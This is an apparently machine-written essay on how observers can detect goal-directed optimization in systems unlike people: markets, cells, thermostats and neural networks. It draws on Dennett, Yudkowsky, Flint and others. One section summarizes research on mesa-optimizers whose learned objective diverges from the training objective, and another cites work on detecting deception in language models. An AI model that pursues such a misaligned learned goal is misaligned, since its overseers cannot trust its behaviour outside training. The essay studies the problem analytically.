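# Detecting goal-directed optimization in systems that do not behave like people

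## The question, and why human cues do not answer it

An *optimizer*, in the broad sense, is a process that reliably pushes its surroundings toward outcomes that rank high by some criterion. Examples include a chess program, a person looking for a job, and natural selection. People usually look for optimizers by looking for things that act as a person would, but this method finds only the optimizers that resemble people. The study of how to detect optimizers exists because of this limitation, and it draws on machine learning, economics, biology and the philosophy of mind.

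In the most restricted version of the problem, the observer has only a record of one history out of the many that could have happened. The observer cannot inspect or rerun whatever produced it, and cannot assume that the process, if there was one, aimed at anything a human would care about. The question is whether the record contains enough information to distinguish steering from chance. People searching for alien life face roughly this question. The problem is usually easier on Earth, where an observer can often disturb a system or read its internal state, but comparing the system to humans may help just as little.

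Firms in a market each set prices for their own profit, and the resulting prices may or may not serve an end that no single firm chose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone might suspect a recommender system of trying to influence a user's preferences but have no clear idea in what direction. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents for cosmology research that divides a problem among several language models, each with its own context and tools. Such a pipeline, as a whole, might come to pursue a goal that appears in nobody's instructions.

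### Seeing purpose, and missing it

It takes very little to make people see purpose. The best-known demonstration is *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), which used a film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, one section of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the figures from cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and shifted them a little between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

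Heider and Simmel asked the 34 women in the first group only to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely as geometry, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people but birds in two reports. Nineteen women told a connected story. The second group, of 36, had to treat the shapes as persons and answer ten questions about the film. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, a bully, or something similar, and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still reported human actions, but their stories varied widely. One viewer saw a prisoner and his would-be executioner, and another saw Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

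The backwards showing of the film bears most directly on detection. Heider and Simmel had arranged the cardboard shapes into a fight and a chase, so a viewer who reported a chase in the forward version was recovering something the two psychologists had put there. Nobody composed the action in the reversed version. But the study was designed to find which features of movement produce which interpretations, and it did not mark answers right or wrong. Its results therefore measure how readily people see purpose and give little evidence of how often they are mistaken.

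An observer who finds an optimizer where none exists makes a *false-positive* error. Clear cases come from displays with no agent behind them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes randomly moving shapes that seem to chase one another if they face the right way, and images of pure noise in which people reported letters or faces more than a third of the time after a hint that some might be present. The usual explanation, set out by Macrine (2026) in *The Embodied Hijack*, is evolutionary. Mistaking the wind for a predator did an ancestor far less harm than overlooking a real one, so selection favoured minds prone to false alarms. On Macrine's account, knowing better does not stop this tendency. People apologise to a code assistant, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens", while accepting that the system has no inner life.

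A mind with such a low threshold can still make the opposite mistake, the *false negative*, which is to overlook an optimizer that is there, because the threshold is low only for certain signs. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* lists several that make a moving object look alive: it avoids obstacles, it chases or approaches other objects, and its movements depend on theirs. All of these require a body moving in a visible space, which a market, for example, does not have.

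People also attribute more mind to things that move at close to human speed. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) had 240 people rate humans, animals, plants and a rock on speed and on how much each seemed to have a mind, by marking a 115-millimetre line. Humans averaged 108 for mind, sunflowers 11 and the rock 6. Among the animals, people gave the highest mind ratings to those they judged to move at nearly human speed. In a later experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon blob ooze down a street, eating objects. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, while the people in the background moved faster or slower. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people in the background moved at the same speed as the blob.

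That last effect was small, accounting for about four percent of the variation in ratings. *Timescale Halo* reports that people generally judge targets of average speed more favourably, so the ratings may partly measure liking. The ratings were also of how much mind people saw in the target, and a sunflower that turns toward the light can be a modest optimizer without having a mind. Still, if pace determines whether people think to ask about purpose, they will tend not to ask about a process that takes decades or a few milliseconds.

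Distributed systems are also easy to overlook because what they learn or pursue can belong to the whole rather than to any one part. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in the skin of the paw touch the lever, cells in the gut receive the food, and no cell does both, so the learned connection belongs to the whole animal. The rat is easy to notice because it has a single, moving body, but the same arrangement is much harder to spot without one. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes planarian flatworms in water containing barium, which blocks their potassium channels and makes their heads burst. The worms grow new heads that tolerate barium by turning a very small number of genes up or down, although nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for it. If this is the pursuit of an outcome, it takes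 place in changing levels of gene activity, which people are not equipped to see.

These biological cases show that people could miss an optimizer, but not how often they do, which would be hard to measure with a survey. An experimenter can count false positives by showing people a random display and asking who sees a chase in it. To count false negatives, the experimenter would first need a reliable test for the optimizers that everyone overlooks. The balance between the two errors also differs from that on the savanna, where missing an agent was more dangerous than imagining one. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* argues that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, since either mistake leads people to deal with the system clumsily. That seems right for a regulator watching prices, who can do harm either by prosecuting a nonexistent conspiracy or by missing a real one.

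### The vocabulary

MacDermott and colleagues use a running example that illustrates most of the terms, a mouse in a short corridor. The mouse starts in the middle, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, such as "go toward the cheese". A policy that involves chance gives each possible action a probability. For example, *Beyond AI as Assistants* describes an agent pipeline's policy as a distribution over the next action given the overall goal, the available tools and the context so far. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

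*Goal-directedness* is how strongly a system's behavior is organized around bringing about some outcome. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times in ten is fairly goal-directed, and one that always does is more so. MacDermott and colleagues link goal-directedness to prediction, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it.

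A *causal model* is a set of variables with arrows showing which directly affects which. Here the variables are the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D*, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, *T*. The position affects the move, and the two together settle the result. The model breaks the probability of a whole episode into one factor for each variable, given the variables whose arrows point to it:

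P(S, D, T) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D)

An *intervention* sets a variable, or changes a rule, from outside. To calculate the effect of setting *D*, one deletes the factor P(D | S), substitutes the chosen value of *D*, and leaves the other factors unchanged. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse always goes toward it. An observer who sees the mouse go left can conclude that the cheese is there and that the mouse will eat. But an experimenter who places the mouse on the left learns nothing about where the cheese is, and the mouse will eat only half the time. A recorded history contains only observations, which is one reason the barest form of the detection problem is so hard.

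An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs because of their expected effects. Researchers disagree about how to make the "because" precise. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier characterisations before adding its own. It contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price, whereas the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

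Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer in this stricter sense, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's weights, and it often produces a network that, like the cap, does its job well without searching. But training may also produce a network that runs a search itself, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they take as the opposite of "meta". No programmer wrote down its objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

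Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when such models arise because a developer could build a powerful search by accident, and because that search might optimize for the wrong objective. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to reach either doors or red things. Nobody will know which until it meets a maze with blue doors and red furniture, where an agent that had learned to reach red things would competently navigate to the furniture. They call the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective *inner alignment*. They offer humans as a loose precedent, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet some people choose not to have children.

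Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good results alone can never establish that it is one. Hubinger and colleagues also conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to say whether any given model qualified, because there was no precise general definition and neural networks are difficult to interpret.

### Every behavior fits some goal

Suppose someone claims that a rock on a hillside wants to stay put. If we assign it a utility function that awards one point for every minute it stays where it is, the rock gets the maximum score. If a flood carries it away, we can add a small exception for floods, and its score is perfect again.

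The trick works for anything. Let *h* stand for everything that has happened to a system so far and *a* for an action open to it, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system then scores 1 at every step. No policy could score higher, so the system maximizes the total. This proof uses no facts about the system. Hubinger and colleagues observe that, for a bottle cap, the function amounts to the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies the same point to a creature that only twitches.

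The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this old observation to argue that decision theory does not show that every sufficiently capable system pursues goals. Arguments from decision theory conclude that, whatever one cares about, one does best to give outcomes consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out Shah's reply that any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make behavior goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts this logic but adds that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. The logic is what matters for detection, because "this system maximizes a utility function" is true of every system and so no observation could be evidence for it.

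A constant utility function gives every outcome the same value, so every policy is optimal and the function fits any behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gets the same effect by removing the cheese from the mouse's maze. A mouse that wanders at random then does as well as one that searches persistently, and so does a stone assigned the goal of finding cheese. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives zero in the empty maze, because it scores a goal by how much better it predicts behavior than random choice does. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors tie. For detecting optimizers, this tie is acceptable because a score of zero does not flag any of the behaviors as optimization.

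Both the constant function and the tailored one fit the system's behavior perfectly, but neither helps predict it. The constant function would fit any other behavior equally well. The tailored function rules out everything except what the system does, but it has to be copied from observed behavior, so it cannot be used to predict any action its author did not already know. A perfect fit alone is therefore not evidence that the system is optimizing for a goal.

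The rock is the clearest illustration of what the observer can add. A *baseline* is the behavior or outcome to expect if no optimizer were present. Ordinary physics already predicts that rocks stay where they are, so the supposed desire explains nothing more. A limit on admissible goals might allow only those that take less space to state than the behavior they explain. This would rule out the function that copies the record but not the rock's supposed goal, since "stay put" is about as short as a goal can be. Inside the rock, there is nothing that compares one resting place with another. The observer can also intervene by rolling the rock a metre downhill, and it does not return. The observer has to state the goal before touching the rock, because otherwise a defender could say afterward that the rock only wanted to stay wherever it was.

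## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a thing counts as an agent if treating it as one lets us make good predictions that we could not make before. By this test, a chess computer is an agent and a rock is not. But observers who know different things may succeed with different descriptions of the same system, so philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether agency is a fact about the system at all.

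### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electrical energy through the machine, which would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the *design stance*, the player would work out the move from the program's instructions, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player works out the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and what the computer knows about the board, and expects the computer to make it. Each stance takes less work than the one before because it assumes more. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance assumes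 that the design is also good, so a player who relies on it will mispredict a program with a blind spot.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the object ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. For example, a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room is warm enough. The procedure often gives a short list of predictions instead of a single one. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable.

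The thermostat's "belief" has very little content. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so all it "believes" is that something is too low or too high. Dennett then imagined adding an eye that notices shivering occupants, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until it can only heat rooms. Dennett saw no point at which it suddenly becomes a real believer.

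Dennett's equivalent of the rock was the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett did not count it as a believer because everybody already knew it would stay put and had chosen the belief and desire to match.

This makes the test depend on what the observer could have predicted anyway, and the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to that. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead, particle by particle. They would not need to attribute beliefs to stockbrokers, so stockbrokers would seem to be no more agents to them than the lectern is to us. Dennett replied that the Martians could foresee exactly how a broker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 General Motors shares and still miss a real pattern. They would miss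 it if they did not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the *bit map*, a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He illustrated this with six frames of 900 dots, each made from five black bars with a different amount of random noise added. A bit map can describe any of these frames, or even pure noise, but it always takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise can be described in fewer bits as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…".

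The saving shrinks as the noise grows, and standard information theory shows how fast. If a fraction *p* of the dots break the pattern at random, listing the exceptions as efficiently as possible takes about

900 · H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Recording which of the 900 dots depart from the pattern takes about 422 bits if a tenth of them are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900 bits, and the pattern saves nothing. By the same reasoning, a system can have a real goal in Dennett's sense and still act against it fairly often.

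A code has to cover every possible frame, which would take names of up to 900 bits, so it would be cheating to call the frames A to F and send only a letter. The same reasoning rules out the tailored utility function, because it is no shorter than the record it copies.

One of Dennett's examples is a chess-playing computer with no body, built inside the Game of Life. In this game, devised by the mathematician John Conway, cells on a grid switch on and off by a single rule. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Arrangements of cells can in principle form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. One design, which can also copy itself, needs about 10¹³ cells and would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. To predict the computer's next move from the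 rule alone, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but an observer who guessed that it was playing chess could predict the move just by looking for a good one.

An observer can therefore use the intentional stance to find purpose in something that looks nothing like a person. In 1971 Dennett imagined applying it to the inhabitants of a distant planet and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the observer assumes only that they perceive, act and are rational. But the observer also needs some idea of what they want. Dennett got that idea from natural selection, which favors creatures that do what helps them survive and reproduce. An observer has no such starting point for a neural network or a market. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this argument about language models. Animals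 mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can infer what they believe from what they do. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations would explain the same action. Assuming rationality can also make an observer miss an optimizer, because a system that pursues its goal by strange or clumsy means may look random to someone who expects sensible moves.

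### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a *reference frame*. This is the set of choices an observer makes beforehand about the system's boundary, the variables to consider, which goals are admissible and what counts as adapting. They start from a definition in the philosophy of biology, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer.

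An observer must first decide what counts as part of the thermostat. One who counts only the sensor and the switch will say that the target temperature comes from outside the system, while one who also counts the person who sets the dial will say that the system sets its own target. Abel and colleagues give the example of a learning program that uses a neural network. Its boundary could include the whole network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and the best policy for the program can depend on which boundary the observer chooses.

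An agent also has to be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Whether a thermostat is more like the bird or the wall depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their own method for finding agents depends on this choice. In a model with only the room temperature, the switch and the boiler, the switch appears to control the boiler. Adding the engineer who chose the switching rule makes the switch appear to carry out the engineer's decision.

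Any behavior fits some goal. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but Abel and colleagues point out that one could attribute the same goal to a broken thermostat whose output is stuck at 20. Ruling out the second attribution requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's requirement that the goal be useful for explanation.

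A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This is adapting if any response to a change in input counts, but not if adapting requires changing the rule for responding. The thermostat's rule is fixed, so it will respond to a room at 18 degrees next year exactly as it does today.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one for future work. They also call the observer's choices "arbitrary", which their argument does not establish. They show that two frames can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, but one frame may still be better than the other. "Stuck at 20" already predicts everything the broken thermostat will do, so adding a goal does not improve the prediction. An observer can also tell it from a working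 one by opening a window on a cold day. Observers who draw the system's boundary differently are asking about different systems, so they may not disagree.

### Is agency relative in the way that velocity is?

Velocity depends on a frame of reference, but it is not arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. The passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Once an observer chooses a frame, measurement determines the velocity, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one value into the other. Observers using either frame also agree about what happens, such as when the passenger reaches the door.

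Agency is like velocity, which has a definite value once a reference frame is chosen. Once an observer has decided what counts as adapting, whether a thermostat adapts is a fact about the thermostat. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach. Its measures depend on stated choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match. It denies that this dependence makes agency an arbitrary effect of the observer.

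Agency then differs from velocity, because nobody has found a rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. Two successful descriptions can even give different predictions. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought this understated the problem. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Their accounts of her agree in general but sometimes predict different actions, and each observer attributes his own failed predictions to noise. Suppose both do much better than chance in the long run, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account. Dennett held that both have then found real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes either account the correct one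 of what Ella believes.

A description still has to predict well enough to win bets, as Brown's and Jones's both must. Dennett remarked that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them to others. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the observer's role that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but this seems too strong. Given a frame and a goal, anyone, even someone who would have chosen another frame, can check how much the goal shortens the description of a system's behavior. Investigators should therefore state both the frame and the goal before looking at the evidence. It also makes sense to try several reasonable frames and to trust a verdict more if it holds in all of them.

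### Judging a system by what happens inside it

Some critics accept that the intentional stance can predict behavior well but deny that it explains agency. To predict a network with billions of weights by treating it as an agent, an observer would need to know what goals such a network is likely to have and how they would affect its behavior. A theory of agency should explain this, so the stance does not reduce agency to anything simpler. The critics also point out that real systems have limited time and skill. A chess beginner may be trying hard to win, but this is easier to tell from how the beginner chooses moves than from a list of bad moves. They would therefore judge a system by its cognition, for example by whether it considers a range of plans and chooses among them by their results. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the related objection that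 predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that causes it.

Dennett had a partial answer to the point about limited skill. His observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as the system makes mistakes. But an observer who makes a separate allowance for every mistake ends up with nearly a bit map. It is also hard to say what to look for when judging a system by its cognition. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but it is not clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Dennett thought that behavior could follow a rational pattern without any matching structure in the brain, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

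*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" for when beliefs and desires add something to a mechanical explanation. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. They are all cases of the animal wanting food and doing what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains every time it switches.

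In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence because, they argue, it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They propose looking instead at how the system processes information, and distinguish three classes. In the equations below, *I* is the input, *R* is the response and *ε* is random error.

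A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input:

R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α can change over time but never depends on the input. An ordinary resistor is an example.

A Class II system applies a fixed transformation *T*, which can alter the input irreversibly and can make use of earlier inputs:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

The main example is a memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it.

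In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes in response to what the system has done, according to a rule *G*:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan and colleagues place biological neural networks in this class, along with a memristor that slowly adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity.

They simulated one system of each class, gave each an oscillating input and plotted output against input. The Class I system, a thermostatic switch, produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor produced a loop that it retraced on every cycle, which is a sign of memory. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted because its way of responding was changing. In a further test, they raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 hertz, and the adaptive memristor became more sensitive while the ordinary one settled at a constant level.

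Kagan and colleagues claim that being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The adaptive memristor is in Class III even though, by their own account, it does not learn. An observer who relies on this condition could overlook optimizers. A chess program that searches for the best move by the same method every time applies a fixed transformation, so it belongs in Class II, but it is an optimizer in both the broad sense and the stricter sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

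The classes also depend on the observer's choices. If an observer counts the current transformation Tₜ as part of the system's memory, a Class III system becomes Class II, because it then follows one fixed rule, which is to apply the transformation in memory and update it by *G*. Kagan and colleagues reason similarly about the ordinary memristor. Its response to a given voltage varies with its internal state, but they count its transformation as fixed because the law governing the response does not change. They are also inconsistent about thermostats, putting on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which likewise switch fully on or off, in Class II. The "Bang Bang" thermostat they simulated switches between on and off on a fixed schedule, whatever its input. The three classes can still help compare systems, but only after someone has decided what counts as a system's rule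 and what counts as its state.

### One market with two boundaries

Suppose two petrol stations stand at the same crossroads. Both charge 1.80 a litre, although strong competition would bring the price down to 1.60. An observer could draw the boundary around one station and treat the other as part of its surroundings. The station then looks like an agent that wants to maximize its own profit and keeps its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. The observer could instead draw the boundary around both stations, leaving only drivers and fuel suppliers outside. The pair then looks like one agent that sets both prices to maximize their combined profit.

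Describing the two stations as one agent and describing them as two both lead to a predicted price of 1.80, so a record of steady prices cannot show which description is better. Their predictions would differ if, for example, one station suddenly had to pay much more for its fuel. A single agent controlling both would send most customers to the station with the cheaper fuel, even if this ruined the other. Two stations that each pursued only their own profit would not do this, unless one paid the other to give up its customers.

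Another test would be to replace one of the owners, as Dennett's brokers could be replaced without affecting the market. If the new owner also settles on 1.80, the pattern does not depend on who runs the station. This would fit the idea that the two stations form a single agent but would not prove it, because the new owner faces the same incentives as the old one and might arrive at the same price independently. A regulator could therefore find that the pair behaves like a single seller without showing that either owner agreed to anything.

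## Improbable outcomes and recovery from disturbance

Even if an observer cannot tell whether two petrol stations are one agent or two, the observer can ask how likely the stations' price would be if nobody were steering it. The observer can also disturb the market and see whether the price comes back. Both tests depend only on where a system ends up, so they work on systems that are unlike people and whose internal workings nobody can inspect.

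### Counting bits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the first test into a number in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Besides the outcome *x* that the system reached, the calculation needs a ranking of all possible outcomes and a baseline probability for each. The simplest baseline treats every outcome as equally likely. One adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as *x*, then takes minus the logarithm to base 2:

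optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x | no optimizer)

The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that luck would do as well half as often.

The same outcome can get different scores under different rankings. Suppose ten coins lie in a row on a table, all heads up. Ten coins can lie in 1,024 ways. If more heads is better, no other arrangement is as good as this one, so the chance of a random arrangement doing this well is 1 in 1,024 and the score is 10 bits. If only the first eight coins matter, four arrangements tie for best, because the last two coins can lie either way. The chance is then 4 in 1,024, and the score is 8 bits. If tails are better than heads, every arrangement is at least as good as this one, so the score is zero.

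The score depends just as much on the baseline. Suppose the coins are magnetic and, left alone on this table, end up all heads half the time. The baseline probability of an outcome at least this good is then one half, so the score under the first ranking falls from 10 bits to 1. An observer who did not know about the magnets would wrongly attribute the other 9 bits to an optimizer.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the baseline can mean either what we expect to happen if we do not act or what we expect if we take some default action. Both are easy to imagine for coins, but it is much less clear what a market would do if no firm acted. This is one reason economists compare real markets with simulated traders who bid at random.

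An observer who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome could assign 30 bits to any sequence of thirty coin flips, much as a tailored utility function can fit any behavior. Like Dennett, Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing something as an optimizer shorten the overall description of events, even when that description includes the optimizer's goal. He thought the idea of an optimizer is worth using when an observer can predict the result but not the steps. For example, a passenger in a strange city may be unable to predict any of the driver's turns and still be confident of reaching the airport.

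A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out a statistical problem. The score uses the chance of doing at least this well by luck, as a p-value does, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely this particular outcome is under each hypothesis:

P(x | optimizer) / P(x | no optimizer)

Suppose any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome at least this good only once in 1,024 tries. To decide whether a given number of bits is evidence for or against an optimizer, an observer therefore needs some idea of how capable the suspected optimizer would be, which is hard to get for an unfamiliar kind of optimizer.

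Other commenters object that the score ignores effort. It does not count the system's attempts, and it is the same for climbing a single hill as for finding the highest of many peaks, if the targets are equally small. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) treats biological intelligence as search efficiency, which is closer to what these commenters wanted. The omission matters less for detection, because a system that optimizes slowly and wastefully still counts as an optimizer.

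### The bottle cap and the liver

A high score suggests that something steered the outcome but does not identify what. An obvious way to find out is to remove a candidate system and see whether the outcome gets worse. Some definitions build on this idea and say that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. Filan objects to these definitions in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, because water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, but Filan, like Hubinger and colleagues, attributes the optimization to the cap's designer.

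Filan conceded that the cap does not refute Yudkowsky, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one involving goals. But Filan was uncomfortable with this defense, because a program that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its code, should surely still count as an optimizer.

Filan's other example, the human liver, is too complex to be ruled out in the same way. A person without a liver would die and earn nothing, so the liver greatly raises its owner's bank balance, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing that balance. One reader replied that the liver affects the balance only through health, so health is the better candidate for its goal. Another noted that optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, and suggested that the test detects things that come from an optimizer. Filan answered that natural selection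 would then come from an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection. The reader then added that the optimizer must also be among the thing's causes. This rules out the Holiday Inn case, but it requires the observer to know the thing's history as well as its effects.

A test that removes a suspected optimizer to see whether the outcome changes can also miss a real one. Filan made this point later in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, borrowing from philosophers' stories about a person who acts freely but would have been forced to do the same thing anyway. A heating system with a backup thermostat has the same structure. If the backup takes over whenever the main thermostat fails, removing the main one leaves the room at 20 degrees, so the test misses the device that was controlling the temperature.

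### From torpedoes to basins of attraction

The second test separates the cap from an optimizer more directly, because the cap does nothing to bring back water that is already outside the bottle.

The idea that correcting errors is a sign of purpose comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave the example of a torpedo that steers by signals from its target. The torpedo uses *negative feedback*, which means that the gap between its course and the target controls the rudder, and the rudder closes the gap. They did not call a clock's behavior purposeful, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because a clock has no final state that it works toward. They called a frog's strike at a fly purposeful even though the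 frog gets no feedback once the strike has begun.

Philosophers later described the signs of purpose without mentioning any particular mechanism. Ernest Nagel's two signs were *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence*, the tendency to keep moving toward that end despite disturbances. The biologist Daniel McShea uses both in his account of goal-directed systems.

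In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint described these ideas using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess to 1.7 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one while they roll changes where they all come to rest. The capped bottle isn't one either, because it only keeps water that is already inside, so its basin is no larger than its target set.

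These comparisons of size depend on which variables the observer includes. As one critic noted, a program could have any number of extra variables that it resets to zero at every step. Counting them makes the basin arbitrarily large without enlarging the target, so a trivial program looks like a powerful optimizer. Flint's definition therefore still has the reference frame problem.

### A ball, a heater and a thermostat

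A ball in a bowl passes Flint's test. The target is the bottom, the basin is the inside of the bowl, and if someone pushes the ball up the side it rolls back. A room with an electric heater that runs at constant power passes in the same way. Its temperature *T* follows

C · dT/dt = P − k(T − T_out)

where *C* is the room's heat capacity, *P* the heater's power, *T_out* the temperature outside, and *k* how fast the room loses heat. The room settles when heating equals loss, at T = T_out + P/k. With a 2-kilowatt heater, a loss of 0.1 kilowatts per degree and freezing weather, it settles at 20 degrees. If someone opens the window until the room cools to 15, then shuts it, the temperature climbs back to 20.

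If a 4-kilowatt boiler with a thermostat set to 20 degrees replaces the heater, the boiler runs half the time in the same weather, and the room again returns to 20 degrees after someone opens and shuts the window. An observer who disturbs only the room's temperature cannot tell the two systems apart.

The difference appears when the outside temperature falls to −10. The room with the constant heater settles at 10 degrees, while the thermostat runs its boiler three-quarters of the time and keeps its room at about 20. It can do this until the outside temperature reaches −20, when the boiler is on all the time. The ball behaves like the room with the constant heater, since it comes to rest in a different place if someone tilts the bowl. Both settle wherever the influences on them balance, whereas the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep that balance at about 20 degrees.

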